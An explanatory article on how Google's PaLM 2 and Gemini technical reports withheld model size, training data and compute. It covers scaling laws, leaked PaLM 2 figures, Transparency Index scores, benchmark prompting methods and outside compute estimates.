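# Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini technical reports and the dispute over what they withhold

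## What model reports disclosed before PaLM 2

PaLM 2 and Gemini are families of large language models, programs that generate text by predicting it one piece at a time. Google introduced PaLM 2 in May 2023 and the first Gemini models that December. It described both in technical reports, documents that a developer publishes about its own model, usually without peer review. The PaLM 2 report left out the model's size and the amount of text Google trained it on, and the Gemini reports did the same. A year before PaLM 2, Google had published both figures for its predecessor, PaLM. The dispute over the later reports is largely about whether Google had good reason to stop publishing them.

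### Parameters, tokens and compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Developers measure training data in tokens, pieces of text that are each about a word or part of a word. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

A simple formula ties the three together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations in a transformer, the standard design for language models. For every token that passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then needs a pass backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again. The total is 6 operations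 per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who has two of the three numbers can work out the other, so outsiders could later estimate PaLM 2's compute from leaked figures for its size and data.

The formula is accurate for ordinary models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared its estimates with full counts for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters. The full counts were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimates.

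A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so the parameter count N in a compute estimate has to be the number used per token, not the total. A reader who has only the total will overestimate the compute, tenfold if the model uses a tenth of its parameters at a time. Any Google model with an undisclosed architecture could have been of this kind, since Google had already built the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.6 trillion parameters.

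The formula is also inaccurate for very long inputs, because Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the input. This term grows with the length of the input. For Gopher, a DeepMind model that read 2,048 tokens at a time, it is about 1 percent of the formula's result. If Gopher read a million tokens at a time, it would be about five times the formula's result. Researchers also differ on what to include in N. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them.

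Outsiders want all three figures for practical reasons. Nobody can rebuild a model, even in principle, without knowing its size and its data. The figures are also needed for fair comparison, because a new model may beat an old one through a better method or just through more resources, and a test score alone doesn't show which. Compute gives a fair idea of the money and electricity spent. It also helps readers assess risk, because a model's prediction error falls quite regularly as compute grows, so a reader who knows what went into this model can say at least something about what a larger one might do.

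### What DeepMind and Google used to publish

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model, is the fullest example of the earlier norm of disclosure. DeepMind was then a separate laboratory under Google's parent company, Alphabet. The report gives the model's size (280 billion parameters), the amount of training data (300 billion tokens), and details of its design and training, including the number of layers and the learning rate. It also lists the share of the data from each source: 48 percent from DeepMind's own collection of web pages, 27 percent from books, 10 percent from news, 10 percent from a public web dataset, and the rest from code and Wikipedia.

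They also reported that training took 920 hours on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips at a data centre in Georgia. They calculated emissions of 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide from an estimated 283 watts per chip, a small allowance for the building's energy overhead, and the carbon intensity of the local electricity. They published every input to this calculation, and multiplying them gives 380 tonnes.

The formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, but Rae and colleagues reported 6.3 × 10²³. The formula leaves out the work of recalculating intermediate results that the chips had discarded to save memory, which accounts for much of the gap. The reported figure itself excludes experiments before the final run. A training compute figure can therefore vary by about a quarter depending on what the developer counts, and readers could tell this only because DeepMind explained what it counted.

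Google followed the same norm in its 2022 PaLM paper. It reported training the 540-billion-parameter model on 780 billion tokens with 6,144 TPU v4 chips. By the formula, training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times Gopher's figure.

### The Chinchilla result

Until 2022, most developers used extra compute to train larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reopened the question of compute-optimal scaling, which is how to choose model size and data size together to get the best model from a fixed amount of compute.

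They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. In one they trained each size for several different lengths and noted which run had the lowest error at each level of compute. In another they fixed the compute at nine levels, varied the size, and looked for the bottom of each curve. Finally they fitted an equation to the results:

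L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, the model's error in predicting text. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never completely predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. With compute fixed, a larger model (N) must train on less data (D), and the best split between them is the one with the lowest loss.

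All three methods showed that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about three times the parameters and three times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule regardless of the length of the run, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

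DeepMind then tested the prediction with a new model, Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data, for about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. Because DeepMind had disclosed both compute budgets, and they were nearly equal, readers could credit most of the gain to the split between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues advised some caution on other tests, because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have the test material in its training data, a problem known as data contamination.

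Chinchilla's ratio became a rule of thumb: about 20 training tokens per parameter. The large models of the time were far below it.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
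| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter is less solid than its popularity suggests. DeepMind had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla. A later replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed part of the data and challenged the reported confidence intervals, one of which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. The ratio also gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some developers deliberately train small models far beyond it because small models are cheap to run. An outsider therefore cannot recover a withheld token count by multiplying the model's size by 20.

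*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that Google could have matched PaLM's loss with as little as about a quarter of the compute by using Chinchilla's split between model size and training data. DeepMind had published the method, so every competitor could make the same reduction.

### GPT-4 and the two reasons for withholding

OpenAI openly broke with the norm when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4", OpenAI gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute" or about how it had built the dataset and trained the model. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it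 on weighing competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency".

OpenAI still discussed compute, but only in relative terms. It had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its charts set GPT-4's compute to 1. Readers can see that the prediction worked, but not how much compute the training used or how that compares with PaLM's. OpenAI also admitted that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally ended up in the training data, and it dropped BIG-bench from its results.

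Competition is the easier of the two reasons to believe, because DeepMind had just given its rivals such a large saving. The safety reason is harder to assess because OpenAI did not explain how a parameter count would help anyone do harm. One possible argument is that details of how a successful model was built might help less careful developers build similar models sooner. That argument would be fairly strong for training methods and data, but much weaker for a rounded parameter count.

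*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), from the same month, estimates GPT-4's undisclosed size. It combines OpenAI's chart with the older scaling laws to reach about 17 trillion parameters, then suggests about 1.1 trillion if GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model. The two guesses differ by a factor of 15, and neither is evidence of GPT-4's real size.

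### How the Transparency Index scores a developer

Later in 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), a study led from Stanford, tried to measure how much developers disclosed. It scored ten companies, each represented by its main model, on 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each. Of these, 32 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute; 33 concern the model itself; and 35 concern its distribution and use.

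Two researchers independently scored each answer using public documents. They agreed 85.2 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to contest their scores. Eight did, and they gained 1.25 points on average. Google did not contest its scores. To earn the points for model size, data size and compute, a developer only had to give each figure to one significant figure, such as "500 billion parameters". Eight of the ten companies did not disclose model size, and none gave compute precisely enough to earn the point. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 also scored zero on data size.

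Bommasani and colleagues used the results to answer the argument that competition justifies withholding information. Each of 82 of the 100 criteria was met by at least one company, so they reasoned that disclosure was unlikely to do serious damage to a business. This reasoning is not very convincing for model size, because the two companies that disclosed it, Meta and Hugging Face, had released their models for download, and anyone with a copy can count the parameters. It is somewhat more convincing for data size, because Cohere met that criterion while keeping its model closed.

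The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, but these scores are hard to compare because the method changed each time. In 2024 the companies filled in reports themselves and could add facts they had never published, which accounts for much of the rise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added 55 new questions, revised 36 and kept only 9 unchanged. It deliberately made some questions stricter and scored a different set of companies.

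In the questions on basic facts, a developer in 2023 earned separate points for stating what kinds of input and output its model handled, whether or not it gave the model's size. The 2025 edition combines these facts and the parameter count into one question and awards a point only for a complete answer. Google earned four of six points for basic facts about PaLM 2 and none of four in the nearest equivalent category for Gemini 2.5, although it disclosed neither model's parameter count. Some of the fall in the average does reflect reduced disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025.

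## PaLM 2: the report of May 2023 and the leaked figures

Google announced PaLM 2 at its annual developer conference on 10 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and published a technical report on it the same day. In *Introducing PaLM 2*, Ghahramani (2023), a vice president at Google DeepMind, listed four sizes (Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn, from smallest to largest) but gave no parameter counts. He also listed more than 25 Google products that used the model, including the chatbot Bard.

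### What Google reported

Journalists, analysts and other readers who summarized or excerpted the report agree on its main contents. The most detailed account is Synced's *Google's PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family's Research Advances* (2023), which lists three advances over PaLM: compute-optimal scaling, a better data mixture, and changes to the architecture and training objective.

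Google's researchers ran scaling experiments like DeepMind's for Chinchilla. They concluded that data size matters at least as much as model size, and that the two should grow "roughly 1:1". According to Synced, common practice had been to grow models up to three times faster than datasets, which is roughly what Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised.

The "1:1" means that model size and training data grow at the same rate, not that there is one training token per parameter. Google's *PaLM 2*, a product page, describes the idea as scaling model size and dataset size "in proportion to each other". If the best model with 10 billion parameters needs 200 billion tokens, the best model with 20 billion parameters needs 400 billion tokens and four times the compute. The ratio in this example stays at 20 tokens per parameter, but a constant ratio of 10 or 30 would also fit the 1:1 rule. The product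 page calls this a "new technique", although DeepMind had published it more than a year earlier.

Google was vaguer about the training data. *Google I/O 2023*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, noted that the report listed only broad categories, such as web documents, mathematics, conversational data and books. Google said that non-English text made up a larger share of the dataset than it had for PaLM. It also published a table of the 50 most common languages in its multilingual web documents, with Spanish at 11.5 percent and Chinese at 10.2 percent. But it did not disclose the total behind these percentages, so readers cannot work out how much Spanish text the model was trained on. For PaLM, Google had published both the total, 780 billion tokens, and the share from each source, including the half that came from social media conversations.

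Google trained PaLM 2 on a tuned mixture of objectives, the tasks that a model is optimised for during training. Developers usually choose just one, either predicting the next token or filling in hidden tokens. Google also added control tokens and "canaries" to the data. Control tokens marked a small fraction of the text with a toxicity level, assigned by an automatic rating tool, so that anyone running the model could later use the same tokens to steer its output. Canaries were sequences, in many languages, that would not otherwise occur in the data. A model that can reproduce a canary has memorised that part of its training text, so Google could use canaries to measure memorisation across languages.

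Most of the results in these accounts compare PaLM 2 with PaLM on language exams written for people and on academic benchmarks. The benchmarks Google named include WinoGrande, which tests common-sense reasoning through ambiguous pronouns, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Google also reported that PaLM 2 translated better than PaLM and Google Translate in languages such as Portuguese and Chinese. According to a reader's forum notes, *link palm 2 technical report*, Google claimed that PaLM 2's performance was generally equal to GPT-4's.

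According to Futurum Group, PaLM 2 gave toxic responses more than 30 percent of the time when prompts were openly toxic and 60 percent of the time when they were implicitly harmful. The firm called it refreshing that Google had published such limitations at launch. The report was fairly open about the model's behaviour, including some of its faults, but much less open about what had gone into the model.

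### Size, data and compute without numbers

Google described the model's size and compute only relative to PaLM. Willison (2023), a software developer and widely read blogger, quoted the main passage on the day of release. It describes the largest model, PaLM 2-L, as "significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model" but trained with more compute. The forum notes quote a further statement that the training corpus was "significantly larger" than PaLM's.

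The statement about the corpus adds little to the other two, because a smaller model can use more compute only by training on more tokens. From PaLM's published figures, a reader could work out that PaLM 2-L had fewer than 540 billion parameters, trained on more than 780 billion tokens, and used more than about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Those limits are loose enough to fit both a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens and one with 200 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.7 times as much compute.

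Google also claimed that PaLM 2 could handle longer inputs, but again the report gave no number. The forum notes cite Google's page for developers, which listed a limit of 8,000 tokens. Since Google published the number there, secrecy can't explain why the report left it out.

### The leaked figures

On 16 May, six days after the launch, the American broadcaster CNBC reported figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens from internal Google documents. The British trade publication Computing summarised the story in *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*, without specifying which of the four model sizes the figures describe.

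Computing seems to have been mistaken in presenting the leak as casting doubt on an earlier claim by Google to have used a smaller dataset. Google had said that the model was smaller and, in the passage quoted in the forum notes, that the dataset was larger. The leaked figures agree with both statements.

They also agree with the statement about compute:

6 × (340 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

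This is about 2.9 times PaLM's compute, for a model with 63 percent of PaLM's parameters and 4.6 times its training tokens. The table compares the leaked figures with PaLM's and with those of a hypothetical model that has the same compute and follows the Chinchilla rule of thumb.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (published) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
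| PaLM 2 (leaked) | 340 billion | 3.6 trillion | 10.6 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 247 billion | 4.9 trillion | 20 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |

According to the forum notes, PaLM 2 followed Chinchilla scaling closely. The leaked figures show a large move in that direction, but only to about half the usual ratio of training tokens to parameters. This doesn't necessarily count against the leak, because growing size and data in proportion does not fix the ratio between them. Google's own experiments, which used a more multilingual dataset and different training objectives, may have pointed to a lower ratio. Alternatively, 3.6 trillion tokens may be the size of the dataset, with parts of it used more than once in training. Both the true ratio and the compute would then be higher.

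The figures probably describe the largest model. If they described a smaller one, the largest would need more than 340 billion parameters but still be "significantly smaller" than 540 billion, a narrow range for a family that includes a model for mobile phones. Even if the largest had 450 billion parameters, training it on the same data would have used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about a third more.

If PaLM 2 was a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate is too high, but Google's statement that PaLM 2 used more compute than PaLM limits the error. To exceed PaLM's compute on 3.6 trillion tokens, the model must have used at least 117 billion parameters per token, about a third of the total.

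The leaked figures match everything Google said about the model, but so would many other pairs of numbers, so the match does not confirm them. *The Memo*, a newsletter (lifearchitect, 2023), lists both figures as "confirmed by CNBC", which is too strong, because CNBC's report was a leak and Google had still not published either number four months later. There still seems to us to be a fairly good case for believing the figures, since a news organisation attributed them to Google's own documents and they pass the available checks, but this is much weaker evidence than a published figure.

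Outsiders could establish little about the training run. The same newsletter guessed that Google had begun training in March 2023, because the data ran up to February. If the leaked figures are right, training on the same number of chips as PaLM (6,144), at the same efficiency, would have taken nearly three months, but the launch came only ten weeks after the start of March. Google may have used more chips, or started earlier and added recent data later.

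### What the missing numbers did to Google's main claim

In the passage that Willison quoted, Google concluded from PaLM 2 that "model scaling is not the only way to improve performance". It credited careful data selection and efficient architecture and objectives. Synced repeated this conclusion and treated the benchmark results as validating it.

The results only partly support this claim. PaLM 2-L had fewer parameters than PaLM and did better, but Google had also used more compute and more data, both of which normally improve a model. If the leaked figures are right, compute rose nearly threefold and data nearly fivefold. PaLM had also been trained on so little data for its size that dividing the same compute better between size and data would have produced a noticeable gain by itself. Better data selection and new objectives may well have helped too, but a comparison between PaLM and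 PaLM 2 can't show how much.

Google could have tested its claim about data and objectives by training two models with equal compute and changing one thing at a time, much as DeepMind had done when it compared Chinchilla with Gopher. Even without such a test, publishing the compute figure would have let readers work out how much of the improvement to attribute to ordinary scaling.

### Reactions and Google's reasons

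The press noticed the omissions immediately. TechCrunch wrote that Google, like OpenAI, "didn't provide a lot of the technical details" about training, including parameter counts. The only such details it found in the announcement were that Google had used its JAX software and TPU v4 chips. The Decoder's *Google introduces PaLM-2 and confirms Project Gemini* also noted the lack of exact sizes.

At the press briefing, Ghahramani answered that larger models are not always better and that the number of parameters is a poor guide to what a model can do, TechCrunch reported. He said people should judge a model by using it.

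This is a reasonable point about capabilities, and Chinchilla, which outperformed a model four times its size, is good evidence for it. It is a weaker reason for withholding the number, because trying out a model doesn't help a reader estimate its cost or compare methods fairly. Google evidently thought size was somewhat informative, since it advertised PaLM 2 as smaller than PaLM and therefore faster and cheaper to run.

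Computing gave a different explanation, reporting that Google and OpenAI both cited competition in the industry. This is hard to reconcile with Ghahramani's answer, because a number that is uninformative about a model should also be of little use to a rival. The competitive argument is stronger for the data, because knowing the sources and their proportions could save a rival a good deal of experimentation. Futurum Group expected Google and Microsoft to keep masking their data sources as competition intensified. It also wanted Google to address the economic costs and environmental impact of its models. DeepMind had addressed the environmental impact of Gopher by publishing its emissions calculation.

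### PaLM 2 in the Transparency Index

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, gave PaLM 2 a score of 40 out of 100, which placed Google fifth of ten companies and slightly above the average. Bommasani and colleagues scored everything that Google had made public by 15 September, including product documentation and policies, so the score covers much more than the technical report. Google earned 19 of the 40 points for distribution and use, which included things like terms of service and a change log. It earned 15 of 33 points on the model itself and only 6 of 32 on what went into it.

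| Area | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Average of ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2.0 |
| Data labour | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1.2 |
| Compute | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1.2 |
| Methods | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1.9 |
| Capabilities | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3.1 |
| Risks | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1.7 |
| All 100 questions | 40 | 48 | 37 |

Google earned its two points for data by describing how it curated and augmented the dataset, but got none for the dataset's size, sources, or copyright and licence status. Its single point for compute was for disclosing who owned the hardware. Naming the type of chip was evidently not enough to earn the separate hardware point, and Google also scored zero on training time, energy use and carbon emissions. It got no point for training objectives, even though it had advertised the new mixture of objectives as one of PaLM 2's main advances.

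OpenAI scored 7 of 32 on the questions about what went into the model, one point more than Google, even though it had openly refused to describe how it built GPT-4. The two companies scored the same on data and compute.

The leak did not affect Google's score, because Bommasani and colleagues counted only information from the developers. If Google had confirmed the two leaked numbers, it would have gained one point for model size and one for data size, for a total of 42. Those two numbers would have let anyone estimate PaLM 2's training compute, but the index gives every question equal weight, so they count the same as a change log and a terms-of-service page.

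## Gemini 1.0 and 1.5: long author lists and missing details

Google released Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, seven months after PaLM 2, and described it in a technical report titled *Gemini*. The family came in three sizes: Ultra, the most capable; Pro, cheaper and faster; and Nano, which ran on phones. The report describes the training hardware in some detail and discusses fairly openly how easily benchmark scores can change. But it gives no parameter count, token count or training compute for Ultra or Pro.

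### What Google disclosed about Gemini 1.0

Google did publish the sizes of Nano's two versions, which have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Each parameter takes up 4 bits, so the models need roughly 0.9 and 1.6 gigabytes of memory. Google did not explain the exception. One plausible reason is that publishing the parameter counts revealed little, since anyone with a suitable phone could have estimated them from the file size.

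The report has much less on the design of the larger models. Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models*, a newsletter article from the same month, complained that a 62-page paper had only four paragraphs on architecture. Those paragraphs describe Gemini as a transformer that accepts up to 32,000 tokens at a time and that Google trained on text, images, audio and video together from the start.

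The section on hardware is better. Google trained Ultra on its TPUv4 chips, grouped into pods of 4,096, and linked pods in several data centres. With so many chips, failures are routine. The usual safeguard is to save the model's state to storage at intervals, go back to the last save after a failure, and repeat the lost work. Google instead kept spare copies of the state in memory and restarted from an intact one. In its largest training job, the share of time spent on useful new steps rose from 85 to 97 percent.

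Google also described a rarer problem, silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong result without signalling an error. It expected this to affect training every week or two. Its engineers had made the whole system deterministic, so they could replay a computation exactly and find the faulty chip.

Readers can't calculate the training compute from these details, because Google left out the number of pods and the length of the run. A TPUv4 chip can perform at most 275 trillion operations per second. If the chips in a pod ran at half that rate for 100 days, the pod would perform about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Three pods would perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and ten would perform 4.9 × 10²⁵, and the report is compatible with either total. Its only comparison is that Ultra used "significantly larger training resources" than PaLM 2.

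These choices fit poorly with the argument that competition requires secrecy. A rival with a large cluster could use Google's recovery method but would learn much less from a rounded parameter count. Google may have thought that its main rivals already knew such methods, or that describing them would help sell its cloud services.

The description of the training data is also four paragraphs long. Google listed the broad types (web documents, books, code, images, audio and video) but not the sources, their shares or the total amount. It filtered out low-quality and harmful content, removed benchmark test sets, and chose the proportions by experimenting on smaller models. Towards the end of training, it increased the weight of "domain-relevant" data but didn't name the domains. It used the Chinchilla approach to set the number of training tokens for the largest models. It trained the smaller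 ones on far more tokens than that approach would give, to improve the performance of models that need less compute to run.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, however, approved of this reticence. He remarked that the data section includes a few technical hints but "wisely says little".

### Why Ultra's MMLU score needs its footnote

Google's headline result was that Ultra was the first model to reach human-expert performance on the exam benchmark MMLU. Ultra scored 90.04 percent, and the benchmark's creators put human experts at 89.8 percent. The abstract of *Gemini* reports this result without mentioning how Google prompted the model.

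Google used a new method it called uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. For each question, Ultra wrote out its reasoning and an answer 32 times. If enough of the answers agreed, Google used the most common one. Otherwise it used the answer that the model rated most likely without written reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement for each model using a part of the benchmark reserved for tuning.

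The main results table also gives scores from the plain method, in which the model sees five example questions and then answers once. Ultra scored 83.7 percent that way and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. An appendix gives more comparisons.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
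| 32 reasoned answers, no fallback | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned answers, with fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra beat GPT-4 by only one of these four methods, the one Google devised, and the claim about human experts also depends on that method. In the appendix figures, adding the fallback raised Ultra's score from 85 to 90 percent, so written reasoning had lowered its overall score by 5 points on the questions where its 32 answers disagreed. On the questions where they agreed, reasoning raised the overall score 6 points above the 84 percent baseline. GPT-4 did not have this weakness when its answers disagreed, so the fallback did not raise its score.

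Google did nothing improper here, since it ran GPT-4 by the same method and printed the less flattering numbers. But a chatbot user normally gets one answer, not a vote among 32, and only someone who read past the summary would learn that the ranking reversed. The example shows how much a single undisclosed detail could change, and no later table supplies the missing details about training data and compute.

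### How training data moved the other scores

Ultra scored 87.8 percent on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, with ten examples in the prompt. That was well below the 95.3 percent that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 and only a point above PaLM 2-L's score.

Google's researchers then trained the models for a hundred more steps on website extracts that corresponded to HellaSwag's training set, which they had kept out of Gemini's original data. This was a tiny addition to a run of that size. Ultra's score rose to 96.0 percent with one example in the prompt, compared with 92.3 percent for GPT-4 when Google tested it the same way. The gain is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain because the number of examples in the prompt also changed.

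Google itself concluded that benchmark results are "susceptible to the pretraining dataset composition", which is a strong reason to want to know that composition. GPT-4's higher score may reflect better common sense, or OpenAI's data may have contained similar web pages, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which. Outsiders have the same problem with Gemini's other scores. Google reported that it searched for leaked test data after training and dropped one benchmark, LAMBADA, because of what it found, but readers cannot check how thorough that search was.

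FLEURS, a speech recognition test, is a similar case. Gemini Pro got 7.6 percent of words wrong, compared with 17.6 percent for OpenAI's Whisper and 11.8 percent for Google's own earlier speech model, USM. Google disclosed that it had trained Pro on the FLEURS training set, and that without this data the error rate was 15.8 percent. It noted that this was still better than Whisper's rate, but not that it was worse than USM's.

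Google responded to the problem by adding tests that were too new to be in the training data or that it had written itself. Ultra's lead over GPT-4 on these was small. It scored 74.9 percent against 73.9 on a new set of programming tasks, and 74.4 against 73.8 on a translation test from 2023. On 150 recent questions from American mathematics competitions, it solved 32 percent and GPT-4 solved 30 percent, a difference of about three questions. These results seem to be the report's best evidence on how the two models compared, and they suggest that the models performed about equally well.

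At launch, Google had put only Pro into its Bard chatbot, so nobody could check any of this by using Ultra, the model that produced the headline scores. Ghahramani had advised people to judge PaLM 2 by trying it, but they could not do that with Ultra.

### ZDNet's criticism and the later model card

A week after the launch, *Google's Gemini continues the dangerous obfuscation of AI technology* (2023), an article on the technology site ZDNet, called the report "almost completely devoid of any relevant technical details" and accused Google of following OpenAI into secrecy. It also quoted Rowan Zellers, an OpenAI researcher, who found Gemini "super impressive" but was unsure how far to trust the usual text benchmarks. Zellers worked for a competitor, but he was also the lead author of HellaSwag, one of those benchmarks.

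ZDNet complained more specifically that Google had published no model card, a short standard document on a model's uses, tests, limits and risks. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had both led Google's ethical AI team, invented the format with other Google researchers. Even the GPT-4 report included a section modelled on such cards.

The first charge is too broad, because the report has a section on hardware, but it is correct about size, data and compute. The second was correct when ZDNet made it. The December report mentions model cards only as "internal documentation" that would also inform what Google told outsiders "over time". ZDNet mocked Google for putting question marks next to the words "model cards" in this passage. The archived text of 6 December has no question marks there, so the writer may have seen a slightly different copy.

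Google had promised in a footnote to add more details before it made Ultra generally available, and it did expand the report. The later version of *Gemini* (2023) has a new section on how Google adjusted the models after their main training, and a model card for Ultra in the appendix. The card describes the model's inputs and outputs, intended uses, hardware and software, and includes a warning against building Ultra into a product without first assessing the risks of that use. For limitations and test results, it mostly refers readers to the body of the report.

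The card lists both "Compute Requirements" and "Model Stats" as "Not reported". Its entry on training data repeats two sentences from the main text. Google also made a few small edits to the data section itself, such as changing its description of data quality from "critical" to "an important factor", but added no figures. The update therefore addressed the complaint about the missing card but not the complaint about missing details.

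Google added a statement to the hardware section that it owned the chips. PaLM 2 had earned its only compute point in the Foundation Model Transparency Index for the same disclosure.

The next edition of the index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), covered Gemini 1.0 Ultra and reported that Google's score for data had fallen by 20 percentage points since October 2023. PaLM 2 had earned two of the ten points for data, so Google was left with none. The fall is slightly surprising, because PaLM 2 earned its points for describing how Google curated and augmented the data, and the Gemini report also describes filtering and mixing. Part of the explanation may be that the index had switched to scoring reports that the companies filled in. The drop doesn't prove that Google wrote less about Gemini's data than about PaLM 2's, but a score of zero fairly reflects how little a reader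 can learn about where the data came from.

Google's overall score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra was 47 out of 100, 11 points below the average, whereas PaLM 2 had scored slightly above average. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google helped found, and they ranked in the middle. The researchers suggested that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

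### Outside estimates of Ultra's compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Google trained Ultra with about 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly 20 times PaLM's compute and seven times what the leaked numbers imply for PaLM 2. The estimate combines what is known about the hardware with an inference from benchmark scores, and Epoch labels it "low-precision".

To infer a model's undisclosed compute, Epoch uses models whose compute is public to fit a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. It then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch hid the known compute of several models and tried to recover it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

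Because Google followed the Chinchilla approach for its largest models, a reader can estimate Ultra's parameter count and training tokens from its compute. If Ultra is an ordinary model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 645 billion parameters and 12.9 trillion tokens. With the ratio of 10.6 from the PaLM 2 leak, it corresponds to about 890 billion parameters and 9.4 trillion tokens. Both estimates are very uncertain, since the compute figure could be off by a factor of two or more and nobody outside Google knows the right ratio for a mixture of text, images, audio and video.

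Cost estimates have the same weakness. Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training* cites the 2025 AI Index Report's estimate of $192 million for Ultra, the highest among the leading models it covered. The estimate is based on cloud rental prices, but Google used its own chips, so its actual spending could have been quite different.

The missing figure also matters for regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it places extra obligations on the developers of such models. Ultra would probably exceed that threshold even if Epoch's estimate were several times too high. The estimate for its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an average-sized error could put the true figure below the threshold.

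### Gemini 1.5

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 and published a fuller version of its technical report that May. According to published accounts of the report, the model is a mixture-of-experts that could accept inputs of up to a million tokens at launch, and Google again withheld the model's size and the amount of training data.

The mixture-of-experts design and very long inputs both make the missing numbers harder to reconstruct. Estimating compute for a mixture-of-experts model requires the number of parameters used per token, not the total, so a leaked parameter count like the one for PaLM 2 would be ambiguous. Very long inputs add attention computation that the 6ND formula ignores, so a reader would also need to know how much of the training used them.

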